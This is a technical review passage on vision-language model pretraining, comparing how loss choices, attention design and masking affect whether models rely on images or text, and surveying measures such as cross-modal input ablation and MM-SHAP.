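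The score gaps between pretraining corpora in Singh and colleagues' experiments are also ambiguous. A model pretrained on Conceptual Captions may answer fewer questions correctly because it has learned less about the objects in COCO photographs, or because it is biased towards certain answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to predict from the corpus which answers the model should favour, count how often it gives those answers wrongly, and check that the bias changes when they alter the corpus.

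DatologyAI found a likely example of training data shaping a model's answer. When asked about a clock in a picture of people flying kites, its 2-billion-parameter model trained on uncurated data gave the time as 10:10, although the picture contained no clock. Watch advertisements conventionally show that time, and the company attributes the answer to the training data. The answer is a more specific clue than a lower score because it points to a particular kind of image in the corpus. However, it is only one answer, and the company did not remove watch advertisements and retrain the model.

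Wang and colleagues directly measured their largest model's bias toward the label "Male" over "Female" on random ImageNet pictures. The model chose "Male" 86.8% of the time after pretraining on 1 billion distinct pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. Over the same range, its ImageNet error rate fell from 29.6% to 24.9%.

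## Experiments on training objectives and the direction of attention

Unlike the corpus experiments, which changed a model's data and kept its losses fixed, other experiments have kept the data fixed and removed or replaced one loss at a time. These are more direct evidence of why a model comes to rely on one modality, because each loss rewards a different use of the text and the image.

### What each loss rewards

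Suppose two ideal predictors fill in the same masked words $W_m$. One has only the visible words $W_{\setminus m}$, and the other also has the image $V$. The difference between their expected losses is the conditional mutual information

$$I(W_m; V \mid W_{\setminus m}) = H(W_m \mid W_{\setminus m}) - H(W_m \mid W_{\setminus m}, V)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. This is the most that the image can take off the masked language modelling loss. If the text leaves four equally likely animals and the image shows a dog, the image saves 2 bits. If the text already gives the word "on" a probability of 0.95, the image can save at most 0.07 bits.

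Masked region modelling has the same limit in reverse, because the caption helps only with what the visible regions leave uncertain. That may be very little, since regions can overlap. For example, when a dog's region is masked, the bounding box of a nearby couch can still contain most of the dog.

Image-text matching, by contrast, requires both modalities. A random swap pairs an ordinary caption with an ordinary photograph, so neither gives any clue to the label by itself. If half the pairs match, a model given only one modality can't get its average loss below 1 bit. With both, a single recognisable object may be enough to tell whether a pair matches.

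Training a model only on masked words and matching rewards it for using images to predict words and for comparing images with text, but does not directly reward it for predicting image content from text.

### Removing one loss at a time

Hendricks and colleagues pretrained their ViLBERT-like model on Conceptual Captions with different sets of losses. The scores are again the percentage of searches in which the model, without fine-tuning, ranks the correct photograph first.

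| Losses | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words, masked regions and matching | 41.9 | 21.3 |
| Masked words and matching | 41.1 | 22.4 |
| Masked regions and matching | 20.2 | 9.7 |

Removing word prediction halved both scores. Removing region prediction lowered one slightly and raised the other, so retrieval hardly depended on it.

Word prediction may matter so much here partly because the model started from random weights. Without that loss, it had to learn English from the matching labels and the detector's object classes. UNITER started from BERT's weights, and pretraining it on matching alone worked almost as well as pretraining it on masked words alone. Those scores came after fine-tuning, which can also narrow such gaps, so the comparison is only weak evidence. But the fall to 20.2 probably reflects worse knowledge of language as well as weaker links between words and images.

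The benefit of region losses is clearer in UNITER's ablation. Chen and colleagues added two of them to masked-word prediction and image-text matching, which raised the sum of five scores by 6.93 points. Retrieval on Flickr30k accounted for 3.84 of those points and RefCOCO+ for 1.77, while VQA 2.0 improved by only 0.37. The gain also depended on what the model predicted for each region. Predicting the detector's top class added 0.93 points to the total, predicting its full distribution added 4.05, and regressing the region's features added 3.20.

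Hyperparameter tuning may explain much of the disagreement. To reach 41.1 without the region loss, Hendricks and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.00176 to 0.001 and changed its decay schedule. The same changes barely affected the model with all three losses. Removing a loss alters the size and noise of the updates, so settings that suit three losses can work poorly for two. If the settings stay the same, the region loss appears to give an advantage that a better learning rate would also provide. If Chen and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters throughout, some of their 6.93 points could come from this effect.

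It probably isn't the whole explanation. UNITER also differed in its corpus and starting weights, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it before testing. Region prediction could plausibly help on RefCOCO+, where the answer is a region, but Hendricks and colleagues didn't test on that benchmark. Their result does show that a model trained without its only direct reward for predicting image content from text can still retrieve photographs about as well. Retrieval scores are therefore a poor guide to language-for-vision.

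Hendricks and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no matching loss with a contrastive one, in which the model picks the true image-text pair from among many false ones. A contrastive loss with 1,024 false pairs raised the Flickr30k score from 15.0 to 19.7 for a model whose image and text layers never attend to each other. A model with one cross-attention layer scored 37.3 with the matching loss and 35.7 with a contrastive loss using 32 false pairs, the most that fitted in memory.

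### Which modality attends to the other

That gap suggests that attention between the modalities matters more than the exact matching loss. Hendricks and colleagues examined this by restricting which tokens could attend to which. Their default, co-attention, is the cross-attention of a dual-stream model, and merged attention is the joint attention of a single-stream model. Language-query attention only lets words attend to image regions, and image-query attention only lets regions attend to words.

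Each layer contains several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation, each with its own weights. A one-way design has half as many heads as the equivalent co-attention model, so Hendricks and colleagues also tested one-way designs with 24 heads instead of 12.

| Attention | Flickr30k, no fine-tuning | Flickr30k, fine-tuned | COCO, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-attention | 41.9 | 59.1 | 21.3 |
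| Merged | 40.0 | 57.0 | 19.6 |
| Language-query, 12 heads | 24.4 | 45.1 | 13.8 |
| Language-query, 24 heads | 33.6 | 52.5 | 17.0 |
| Image-query, 12 heads | 31.3 | 48.4 | 16.1 |
| Image-query, 24 heads | 31.6 | 46.3 | 16.0 |
| Modality-specific (no attention between modalities) | 16.9 | 15.4 | 8.0 |

Attention in both directions was clearly better than attention in one direction. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since a co-attention model with a single head scored 38.2 on Flickr30k and a co-attention model with a single multimodal layer scored 37.2, both above the best one-way model.

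The better direction of attention depended on the number of heads. Image-query attention did better on all three tests with 12 heads, and language-query attention did better on all three with 24. The results therefore don't support the idea that it is inherently more useful for words to draw on images than for images to draw on words. If trained models still do more of the former, the cause is more likely to be their data, targets or losses.

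The one-way models also help to interpret the loss ablation. In an image-query model, words cannot attend to the image, so masked language modelling relies on text alone. The 12-head version still scored 31.3, well above the 20.2 of the co-attention model trained without masked language modelling. Learning to predict text seems to have been useful even without access to the image.

### Object tags as a second route for image content

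Oscar complicates the distinction between text and image because its detector's object tags enter the model as words. If training masks "dog" in the caption, the model can copy the answer from the tag without using a region vector. The answer still depends on the photograph, but the detector has already recognized the dog. An experiment that blanks out the regions but keeps the tags would therefore underestimate how much the model depends on the image.

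Object tags provide only part of the information that image regions do. In the Oscar paper, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for retrieval on COCO without any image-text pretraining and varied which parts of the input could attend to each other. The model ranked a correct caption first in 75.4% of searches when the caption could attend only to the regions, and in 32.3% when it could attend only to the tags. With full attention among captions, tags and regions, the model did so in 77.3% of searches.

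Adding tags during pretraining had a larger effect. The same measure was 84.4% without tags, 88.4% with tags from a detector trained on Visual Genome and 85.9% with tags from one trained on Open Images. In the opposite task, finding the photograph for a caption, the Open Images tags gave no benefit (72.9%, compared with 73.1% without tags). Li and colleagues suspect that the Visual Genome detector's more varied list of objects mattered more than the Open Images detector's greater precision.

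In *VinVL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced Oscar+, a successor to Oscar. It replaces Oscar's tag-swapping loss, which a model might be able to solve from text alone, with a three-way choice between a full match, a wrong caption and wrong tags. For question-answering data, the question takes the place of the caption and the answer takes the place of the tags. They compared several versions of the loss in a small model with four transformer layers.

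| What the loss swaps | VQA 2.0 | COCO, finding captions |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and answers (Oscar) | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| Answers only | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| Captions and questions | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Either side, with three possible answers (Oscar+) | 69.8 | 78.3 |

The three-way loss improved retrieval by 4.4 points over Oscar's. One plausible reason is that a mismatch between the caption and the tags doesn't show which is wrong, whereas the image regions do. Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the loss closely resembles both tasks they tested. Repeating the comparison without the image regions would show whether the three-way loss makes the model use them more.

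The choice of loss made almost no difference to question answering, even at full size. Replacing Oscar's pretraining with Oscar+, which also had a larger corpus, raised accuracy from 72.38% to 72.46%. Replacing the detector with a larger one trained on four datasets then raised it to 74.90%. Neither Oscar nor Oscar+ has a loss that predicts region vectors or classes. The new detector also raised accuracy by 2.82 points without image-text pretraining, so better image input can improve a model even if no loss requires it to predict that input.

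### Masked words that need no image

Hendricks and colleagues found that word prediction was the most valuable of the losses they removed, but a model can predict many of the words without the image. In *Leveraging per Image-Token Consistency for Vision-Language Pre-training*, Gou, Ko and colleagues (2022) gave a text-only model and a vision-language model the same captions with the same words masked. The text-only model recovered about 70% of the masked words, and the vision-language model recovered about 80%.

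They also replaced some of the visible words with plausible alternatives from BERT, so that the caption no longer matched the photograph. The models with and without an image lost the same share of their original accuracy, although a model that used the image to check the text should have lost less. This is stronger evidence of reliance on text than the 70% figure, because the text was misleading while the image was still correct.

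This reliance on text fits Tan and Bansal's suspicion that starting from BERT's weights does harm. Doing so lowered the Flickr30k score of Hendricks and colleagues' main model by about two points. However, it also took 0.6 points off the score of a simpler model they trained without a word-prediction loss. The suspicion can't explain that smaller drop, if it is more than noise.

*Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 45% to 50% of the masked tokens in common pretraining corpora are punctuation or stop-words (very common words such as "the" and "on"), which are easy to predict. Captions are also short. If each word has a 15% chance of being masked, a six-word caption has a 38% chance of having no word masked. In LXMERT's corpus, 36% of sentences had no masked token.

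They then tested the published LXMERT with and without the image, counting a prediction as correct if the right word was among the model's top five.

| Masked words | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 89% | 78% |
| Stop-words and punctuation | 98% | 96% |
| All other words | 76% | 56% |

The image mattered most for words that name objects. In "A person performs a stunt jump on a ___", the probability of "motorcycle" rose from about 2% without the image to 78% with it (losses of 3.96 and 0.25). Without the image, the top guesses were places such as "building" and "beach". These gaps may overstate how much the image is needed, because LXMERT had learned to predict words with an image present, while Gou and colleagues trained their text-only model for the task.

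Bitton and colleagues pretrained LXMERT again, masking exactly one object word in nearly every sentence. With 10% of the pretraining data, accuracy rose by 4 points on NLVR2 and by less than a point on each of two question-answering tests, VQA 2.0 and GQA. With all the data, the NLVR2 gain shrank to about 1 point and the other gains were minor. Masking one random word per sentence also beat the original method, so part of the benefit came from never leaving a sentence unmasked, but masking an object word worked better.

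A model trained on half the data with only object words masked ranked the correct stop-word in its top five predictions only 4% of the time, and the correct attribute, such as a colour, 22% of the time. It still answered GQA questions about attributes slightly better than the model trained with ordinary masking (63.96% compared with 63.17%). Most of what ordinary masking teaches about function words appears to be unnecessary for these tasks.

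Masking more of the caption is another way to make the remaining text less sufficient for predicting the hidden words. In *Uniform Masking Prevails in Vision-Language Pretraining*, Verma, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested five ways of choosing which words to mask, at rates from 15% to 75%. They used ViLT, a single-stream model that takes image patches directly instead of detected regions. Raising the rate from 15% to 60% improved results for nearly every combination of task and masking method. With random masking, the gain was 1.6 points on VQA 2.0 and around 3 points on Flickr30k image retrieval.

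At a masking rate of 15%, random masking was usually worse than the alternatives, as Bitton and colleagues had found. At 60%, it was competitive on most tasks, though other methods still usually did better at retrieving COCO photographs. When most of a caption is masked, the remaining words reveal less about the missing ones, whichever words remain. A higher rate also gives the model more words to predict per caption, so these gains in accuracy don't by themselves show that the model uses the image more.

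Gou and colleagues' remedy, EPIC, replaces words closely tied to the image with alternatives from a language model, and the vision-language model judges whether each word in the sentence fits the picture. If "yellow hydrant" becomes "green hydrant", the sentence still reads well, so the model needs the image to detect the error. They compared EPIC with replacing words at random, which often produces nonsense that a model can detect from the text alone.

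Without fine-tuning, the original model ranked the right Flickr30k photograph first in 67.7% of searches, compared with 69.0% for the version trained with random replacements and 71.5% for the one trained with plausible replacements. Choosing words tied to the image raised the figure to 72.5%. Plausible replacements beat random ones on all seven measures. Both versions had the model judge every word, so the most likely reason for the difference is that plausible errors are harder to find from text alone.

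### Visual prediction targets in generative models

Most current vision-language models process an image and then generate text one token at a time. Their loss covers only the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, v)$$

Here $y$ is the response, $T$ its length, $x$ the prompt and $v$ the image tokens. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that this loss gives the model no incentive to preserve image content in the visual tokens. Image details affect the loss only when they help predict the text, much as in a vision-and-language BERT without region prediction.

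*Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) added a visual target to a 7-billion-parameter generative model. Its method, LaVer, masks some image tokens in a separate, image-only sequence and trains the model to predict what a slowly updated copy of itself outputs for the unmasked image. Because the sequence contains no text, this objective rewards the model only for keeping track of the image, whereas masked region modelling can also reward it for using text to predict image content.

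On its own, the new loss backfired. Average accuracy over 17 benchmarks fell from 55.72% to 53.76% with the SigLIP 2 image encoder, because the model found a shortcut: it made its image tokens more alike, which made them easier to predict. Li, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty based on the matrix $G$ of cosine similarities between image tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGA}} = \big\lVert \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{model}} - G_{\text{copy}}\big) \big\rVert_F^2$$

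The penalty applies only where two tokens are more similar in the trained model than in its copy. Adding it raised average accuracy to 57.87%. LaVer also lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions and encodes their two-dimensional positions, and those changes alone raised accuracy to 56.43%. So the visual losses account for about 1.4 of the 2.15 points gained.

The model seems to have used images more. It gave more attention to image tokens, and its score on MMVP, a test of visual details that image encoders often miss, rose from 43.5% to 50.2%. Its score for reading text in images rose from 536 to 639 out of 1,000. Attention weights alone would be weak evidence, but the higher scores support them because both tasks depend heavily on what is in the picture. The experiment didn't measure how much the answers changed when the image was missing or wrong, so the gains could come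 from more accurate image tokens as well as from less reliance on text.

The choice of target also matters when visual prediction starts earlier in training. In *VIVAS*, Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) converted images into discrete codes, added the codes to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to predict them along with words. They pretrained four versions on 500 billion tokens each and tested them on 12 benchmark measures. Compared with training on text targets alone, codes learned purely by reconstructing images worsened all 12 scores, while codes based on SigLIP 2, which had learned from image-text pairs, improved nine and worsened three.

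Codes that combined SigLIP 2 with DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text, improved all 12. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 56.3% on a test of two-dimensional visual understanding and from 65.7% to 72.2% on a test of whether objects are present. Some of this improvement may come from knowledge passed on from DINOv3. Kan and colleagues didn't test codes from DINOv3 alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of DINOv3 itself from the effect of combining it with an encoder that had learned from text.

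## Removing one modality to measure cross-modal dependence

Frank and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions about one modality depend on the other, using a method they call cross-modal input ablation. They had pretrained models predict masked words or image regions, as in pretraining, then removed some or all of the other modality and recorded how much the predictions worsened. If a model uses the image to predict words, removing the image should raise its loss. The method needs no further training and no interpretation of attention weights.

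### Data, models and conditions

The test data come from Flickr30k Entities, in which annotators linked phrases in Flickr30k captions to boxes around the objects each phrase refers to. Its validation set has 1,000 photographs with five captions each. A caption has 2.89 linked phrases on average, and 78% of the phrases refer to a single object. This gives 14,433 test cases, each a phrase with its object or objects.

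Frank and colleagues tested five models from the VOLTA comparison: ViLBERT, LXMERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. All five started from BERT's weights and were pretrained on the same corpus with the same three losses. Results were averaged over ten pretraining seeds per architecture. As a text-only control, they trained BERT for five more epochs on the captions from Conceptual Captions, which gave it as many word-prediction updates as the other models.

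In the vision-for-language test, a model predicts the words of one phrase under three conditions:

- **None:** the model has the whole image.
- **Object:** the model loses the regions that show the phrase's object.
- **All:** the model loses every region.

In the language-for-vision test, the model predicts the detector's class distribution for a region that a phrase refers to. The None condition keeps the whole caption, Phrase removes only the matching phrase, and All removes every word. Comparing partial and full removal helps show whether a model links particular words to particular regions or uses the other modality as a general hint about the scene.

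The choice of replacement matters because an unfamiliar input can spoil a prediction even when the model doesn't need the missing information. Frank and colleagues replaced removed regions with the average region vector of the evaluation data, which resembles a normal input but contains no information specific to the photograph. They replaced removed words with the mask token and the region to be predicted with a vector of zeros, both of which the models had seen in pretraining.

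Because the detector's boxes overlap, removing a single region isn't enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). Frank and colleagues added a stricter one, intersection over target (IoT). For a target box $b_i$ and another box $b_j$,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|b_i \cap b_j|}{|b_i \cup b_j|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoT} = \frac{|b_i \cap b_j|}{|b_i|}$$

During pretraining, the models had masked every region whose IoU with the chosen region exceeded 0.4. This rule came from *12-in-1* (2019), a multi-task successor to ViLBERT. For the ablation tests, Frank and colleagues removed every region with an IoT above 0.5.

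### A worked example

Suppose the caption is "A girl hits a tennis ball" and the model has to predict "a girl". The probabilities below are invented. The loss is the sum of $-\log_2 P$ over the two words.

| Condition | P("a") | P("girl") | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 + 1.32 = 1.47 |
| Object | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 + 2.00 = 2.15 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 + 3.32 = 3.47 |

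Removing the girl's regions costs 0.68 bits and removing the whole image costs 2 bits, all of it on the word "girl".

Now suppose the girl's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000 pixels. A second box around the tennis court measures 200 by 150, or 30,000 pixels, and covers 3,000 pixels of the girl's box. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{3{,}000}{4{,}000 + 30{,}000 - 3{,}000} \approx 0.10, \qquad \mathrm{IoT} = \frac{3{,}000}{4{,}000} = 0.75$$

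The IoU rule would leave the court's region in place, although it contains three quarters of the girl's box. The IoT rule removes it.

### Words depend on the image more than regions depend on the caption

Removing the image raised the models' loss on masked words by up to 25%. Removing the caption raised their loss on masked regions by only 1% to 10%, and removing just the matching phrase raised it by 0.5% to 3%. The increases in region loss were statistically significant for every model, so the models did use captions to predict regions, but very little.

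Removing only the object's regions hurt word prediction much less than removing the whole image. This is surprising if the models link "girl" to the region that shows the girl. The remaining regions may still have contained some information about the object. When Frank and colleagues lowered the overlap threshold, so that more neighbouring regions were removed with the object, the loss rose and came closer to the loss from removing the whole image. Some of this increase is to be expected, however, because a low enough threshold removes most of the photograph.

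BERT, the text-only control, had a loss of 7.44 bits on the masked phrases, which fell to 5.39 bits after training on captions. The image-text models had losses below 5.39 bits with the image and above 5.39 bits without it. For a model whose loss rose by 25% when the image was removed, the loss with the image was therefore between 4.31 and 5.39 bits, and the increase was between 1.08 and 1.35 bits. That increase is smaller than the 2.05-bit reduction BERT got from learning how captions are worded, without any images.

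The full rise after ablation overstates how much the image contributes. Without an image, these models predicted words worse than a text-only model trained on the same captions, probably because they had learned to depend on one. The gap between the text-only model and a model given its image is a better estimate of the image's contribution, and it is smaller than the rise.

### Testing possible causes

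Architecture affected the size of the asymmetry but not its direction. ViLBERT's region predictions depended most on the caption and LXMERT's least. Frank and colleagues attribute this to LXMERT's five vision-only layers, which may learn enough about the image to predict a region without text. ViLBERT has no such layers, so it sends region vectors straight into cross-attention. LXMERT also had the lowest region-prediction loss of the five models, even though its predictions barely depended on the caption. Frank and colleagues did not test their explanation by adding or removing vision layers.

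They then changed other parts of pretraining, mostly in UNITER:

- **The region loss.** Regions in one photograph may have similar long tails of unlikely classes, which a model could infer from the visible regions. Predicting only the detector's top class should make this shortcut less useful. After pretraining with such a cross-entropy loss, removing the phrase raised the loss by 1% and removing the whole caption raised it by 4%, much as before.
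- **The starting weights.** BERT's weights might commit a model to language before it has learned anything about images. Frank and colleagues pretrained ViLBERT and UNITER from random weights, which made word prediction worse overall but left the effects of ablation about the same.
- **The order of training.** They trained UNITER on region prediction alone before adding the other losses, once from random weights and once from BERT's. This improved region prediction but did not make it depend more on text.
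- **Masking of overlapping regions.** They pretrained UNITER with overlap thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, using both IoU and IoT, and once without masking overlapping regions at all. None of these changes increased its use of captions.

The last result contradicts an expectation in *12-in-1* that masking overlapping regions would force a model to rely more on language. *12-in-1* reported better performance after it both adopted this rule and stopped predicting masked words and regions in mismatched pairs. Mismatched pairs don't obviously explain an asymmetry between images and captions, because a wrong caption can teach a model that captions are unhelpful, and a wrong image can do the same for images.

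All these variants learned their region targets from the same object detector. If its labels make captions useless for predicting regions, changing the masking or the starting weights can't help much. Despite the null results, these factors could therefore still matter with better labels.

### The detector's labels

To check the detector's labels, Frank and colleagues selected the 10,159 test cases in which the noun in the phrase was also one of the detector's class names. They treated that noun as the correct, human-made label. The detector's top class matched it in only 38% of cases. The correct label was among the top three classes in 55% of cases, the top five in 64% and the top ten in 75%.

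Most mistakes stayed within a broad category, especially people, where more than half of the predictions were wrong. Some of these mistakes are differences in wording. The detector's class list deliberately kept overlapping names such as "person", "man" and "guy", according to *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), which introduced the detector. If a caption mentions a man and the detector chooses "guy", the test counts an error even though the detector recognised the object. The 38% figure therefore measures agreement between the captions' and the detector's vocabularies as well as visual accuracy.

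Noisy labels could hide a model's use of text during testing. For example, a model might correctly predict "girl" from the caption but be marked wrong because the detector's label is "woman". Frank and colleagues tested this by scoring the models against the human labels. Removing the caption still made little difference, even though the caption had contained the correct answer. The same was true when the detector and the human label agreed.

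They favour the remaining explanation, which is noise in the pretraining labels. If the caption says "girl" but the object detector often gives the masked region a different label, the model may learn to rely on the visible regions instead, since their features come from the same detector and may reflect the same biases. They think this noise also explains why UNITER benefited more from predicting the detector's full distribution over classes than from predicting only its top class.

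But Frank and colleagues did not pretrain a model on clean labels, so they could not show that the noise causes the asymmetry. The noise is also not random, because a caption with the word "girl" still makes the detector's various labels for people more likely than "lamp" or "car". A model that used this information could lower its loss. Noise can therefore explain why the models ignored text only if the visible regions already supply most of that information.

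Captions also leave out most of the regions. A Flickr30k caption refers to about 4.4 objects (2.89 linked phrases, with 1.53 objects per phrase), whereas the models receive 36 regions. This comparison is rough because several regions may show the same object, but a randomly masked region will often show something the caption doesn't mention. The web captions used for pretraining match detected objects less often than captions in other corpora do. A model could learn from such pairs that captions seldom help predict masked regions, even if every label were correct.

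Pretraining the same architecture twice on the same images, once with human labels and once with detector labels, would separate these explanations. Another version of the experiment could mask only regions the caption mentions.

### Limits of the comparison

The 25% and 10% figures are not directly comparable because the two losses are measured differently. The word-prediction loss sums the cross-entropy of every token in a phrase, while the region-prediction loss is a single divergence from the detector's distribution. If removing the other modality raises the loss by 1 bit in both tests, a loss that starts at 5 bits grows by 20%, while one that starts at 2 bits grows by 50%.

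Bitton and colleagues tested the published LXMERT on randomly masked words. The exponential of the loss was 3.2 with the image and 8.9 without it. Converted to bits, the loss rose from about 1.7 to 3.2, an increase of 88%. The absolute increase of 1.5 bits is close to the range implied by Frank and colleagues' results, but the percentage increase is over three times as high. The two studies also used different versions of LXMERT and different text, and one scored single tokens while the other scored whole phrases. Bitton and colleagues also removed the image by blocking attention from text to image instead of inserting average region vectors.

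A caption may also add less information to 36 image regions than the image adds to a caption, so even an ideal model would show an asymmetry. Frank and colleagues couldn't estimate how much a caption could have helped because they had a text-only control for word prediction but no image-only control for region prediction. Their test with human labels partly answers this objection, since the models hardly used the caption even though it contained the right label. However, the models had learned to imitate the detector, and that training may have done little to encourage them to use the caption to identify the right label.

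The results also apply only to the model versions tested. The VisualBERT tested was trained with a region loss, unlike the original. Frank and colleagues did not test Oscar, where they would have had to decide whether to remove the object tags along with the regions.

Frank and colleagues also did not test whether the asymmetry predicts performance on downstream tasks. Their models behaved alike under ablation and scored similarly on those tasks, which left little variation to study. They suggest that the asymmetry may reflect years of designing models for tasks like visual question answering, in which the image informs a text answer. Some newer models had already dropped the region loss.

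### A later test with verbs

In *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024) repeated the vision-for-language test with verbs on four of the five VOLTA models. They masked the verb in 11,571 short captions such as "A person walking on a trail" and counted a prediction as correct if the verb was among the model's top five guesses. They then replaced image regions with zeros, either only those around the caption's subject or all of them.

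| Model | Full image | Subject removed | Whole image removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 73.9% | 71.5% | 62.9% |
| LXMERT | 74.6% | 71.6% | 59.6% |
| UNITER | 74.4% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| VisualBERT | 74.3% | 72.2% | 59.9% |

As in the earlier study, removing one object had a small effect and removing the whole image had a larger one. BERT, which was not trained on images or these captions, scored 36.1%. The models scored higher than BERT even without an image, probably mostly because they had learned the language of captions, although a version of BERT trained on captions would have been a better control.

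The models ranked differently in the two studies. In Frank and colleagues' test, ViLBERT depended most on the image and VisualBERT least. In Beňová and colleagues' test, ViLBERT lost the least accuracy, 11 points, and VisualBERT lost over 14. The studies used different words, replacement values and scores, so either ranking may depend on the details of the test. Beňová and colleagues didn't test whether text helps to predict regions, so the other half of the asymmetry still lacks a comparable replication.

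### Why accuracy can mislead

*Perceptual Score* (2021) measures a model's dependence on a modality as the normalised drop in accuracy when that modality's influence is removed, for example by swapping in a random image or text. On visual question answering, LXMERT's score was 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the text.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) object in *MM-SHAP* that accuracy misses cases in which a model uses the image but still gets the answer wrong. (This is Anette Frank, not Stella Frank, who led the ablation study.) They also point out that accuracy makes no sense as a measure for image-text matching. If a caption describes a cat and the photograph shows a dog, the right answer is "no match", and it remains "no match" when the photograph is deleted, even if the model had compared the two correctly.

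When Beňová and colleagues blanked out the whole image in a matching test with about twice as many false pairs as true ones, ViLBERT's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.2%. Without an image, the model rejected nearly every pair, which was usually correct because most pairs were false.

These objections apply less to Frank and colleagues' method than Parcalabescu and Frank suggest, because it measures loss. Loss reflects changes in the probability of the right word even if the model's top guess remains wrong. But it still depends on the right answer, so if the image makes a model more confident of a wrong word, removing the image can lower the loss, and the model will seem not to have used the image.

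### Shares of a prediction in MM-SHAP

MM-SHAP avoids the need for a right answer by dividing the model's output among its inputs. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The players here are text tokens and image patches, and the payoff is the model's output, such as the probability that an image and caption match. A token's Shapley value is the average change in that output when the token joins a subset $S$ of the other inputs:

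$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\mathrm{val}(S \cup \{j\}) - \mathrm{val}(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $\mathrm{val}(S)$ is the output with every input outside $S$ masked. Parcalabescu and Frank add up the absolute values for each modality and report the text's share:

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

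In a simple example with two players, the text and the image, a model gives a matching probability of 0.5 with neither input, 0.5 with the image alone, 0.6 with the text alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the text raises the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 0.25. Adding the image raises it by 0 or 0.3, respectively, an average of 0.15. The text's share of the total increase is 0.25 out of 0.40, or 62.5%.

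Real inputs have too many subsets of tokens to try them all, so Parcalabescu and Frank sampled about twice as many subsets as there were tokens. They also adjusted the number of image patches based on the length of the text, because how the input is divided into tokens can affect the shares.

They tested published versions of LXMERT, CLIP and ALBEF. ALBEF, a 2021 model, combines separate encoders with cross-modal layers and has no region-prediction loss. The figures below are the text's share when the models matched images to captions or answered questions.

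| Model | True COCO pairs | False COCO pairs | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% | 51.5% |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% | Not tested |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned on COCO retrieval | 63.4% | 54.3% | Not tested |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned on VQA 2.0 | 64.1% | 62.8% | 66.7% |

The text's share for LXMERT differed by 27 points between true and false captions, so the model has no single preference for text or images. Fine-tuning also affected the balance between the two. On a set of harder matching tests, the text's share averaged 56.0% for an ALBEF model fine-tuned to locate objects from descriptions and 62.4% for one fine-tuned to answer questions. This is evidence that pretraining doesn't fully determine a finished model's balance.

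The earlier ablation study compares how much images help a model predict words with how much words help it predict image regions. Even if images help more, the model can still predict masked words mainly from the other words. Neither of two later readings therefore follows from the experiment. Parcalabescu and Frank read it as showing that models rely more on vision than on text, and say their LXMERT result agrees. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) cites it among works that show one modality dominating, and says the preferred modality is commonly language.

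A share near 50% can also be hard to interpret. Suppose neither an image nor a caption alone changes a model's matching score, but together they raise it by 2 points. Shapley values then assign each modality 1 point, a 50% share, simply because the task requires both. CLIP's balanced shares may therefore reflect the matching task as much as anything specific to CLIP.

### Scores for recent models

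In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended MM-SHAP to models that generate text. Using 100 examples from each dataset, they found that the text's contribution to answers on VQA 2.0 was 85% for mPLUG-Owl3, 87% for BakLLaVA, and 89% and 97% for two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. When the models explained their answers, the text's contribution fell by 1 to 30 percentage points.

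These shares are far above those of the older models, but the comparison isn't exact because the newer models need longer prompts, and the text in those prompts counts towards the text's share. Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the imbalance comes from training and architecture or from test questions whose wording gives away too much.

A different measure gives much lower figures. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, worked from the models' internal vectors without removing any input. They divided the information about the output into four parts: unique to the text, unique to the image, available from either, and available only from both together. The text's contribution is then

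$$C_T = \frac{U_T}{U_T + U_I}$$

where $U_T$ and $U_I$ are the unique parts. On visual question answering, it was 53.6% for PaliGemma2, 55.5% for BLIP, 59.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and 60.9% for SmolVLM. BakLLaVA, which has the LLaVA-1.5 architecture with a different language model, had scored 87% with MM-SHAP.

The change of language model could account for some of that gap, but the two scores also measure different things. Amit and colleagues' ratio leaves out information that requires both modalities, which questions about pictures often depend on. If an answer depended only on this combined information, both unique parts would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Their method also measures which information the vectors contain, and a model may not use all of it. MM-SHAP tests more directly what the model uses because it changes the inputs, but the changed inputs are unnatural.

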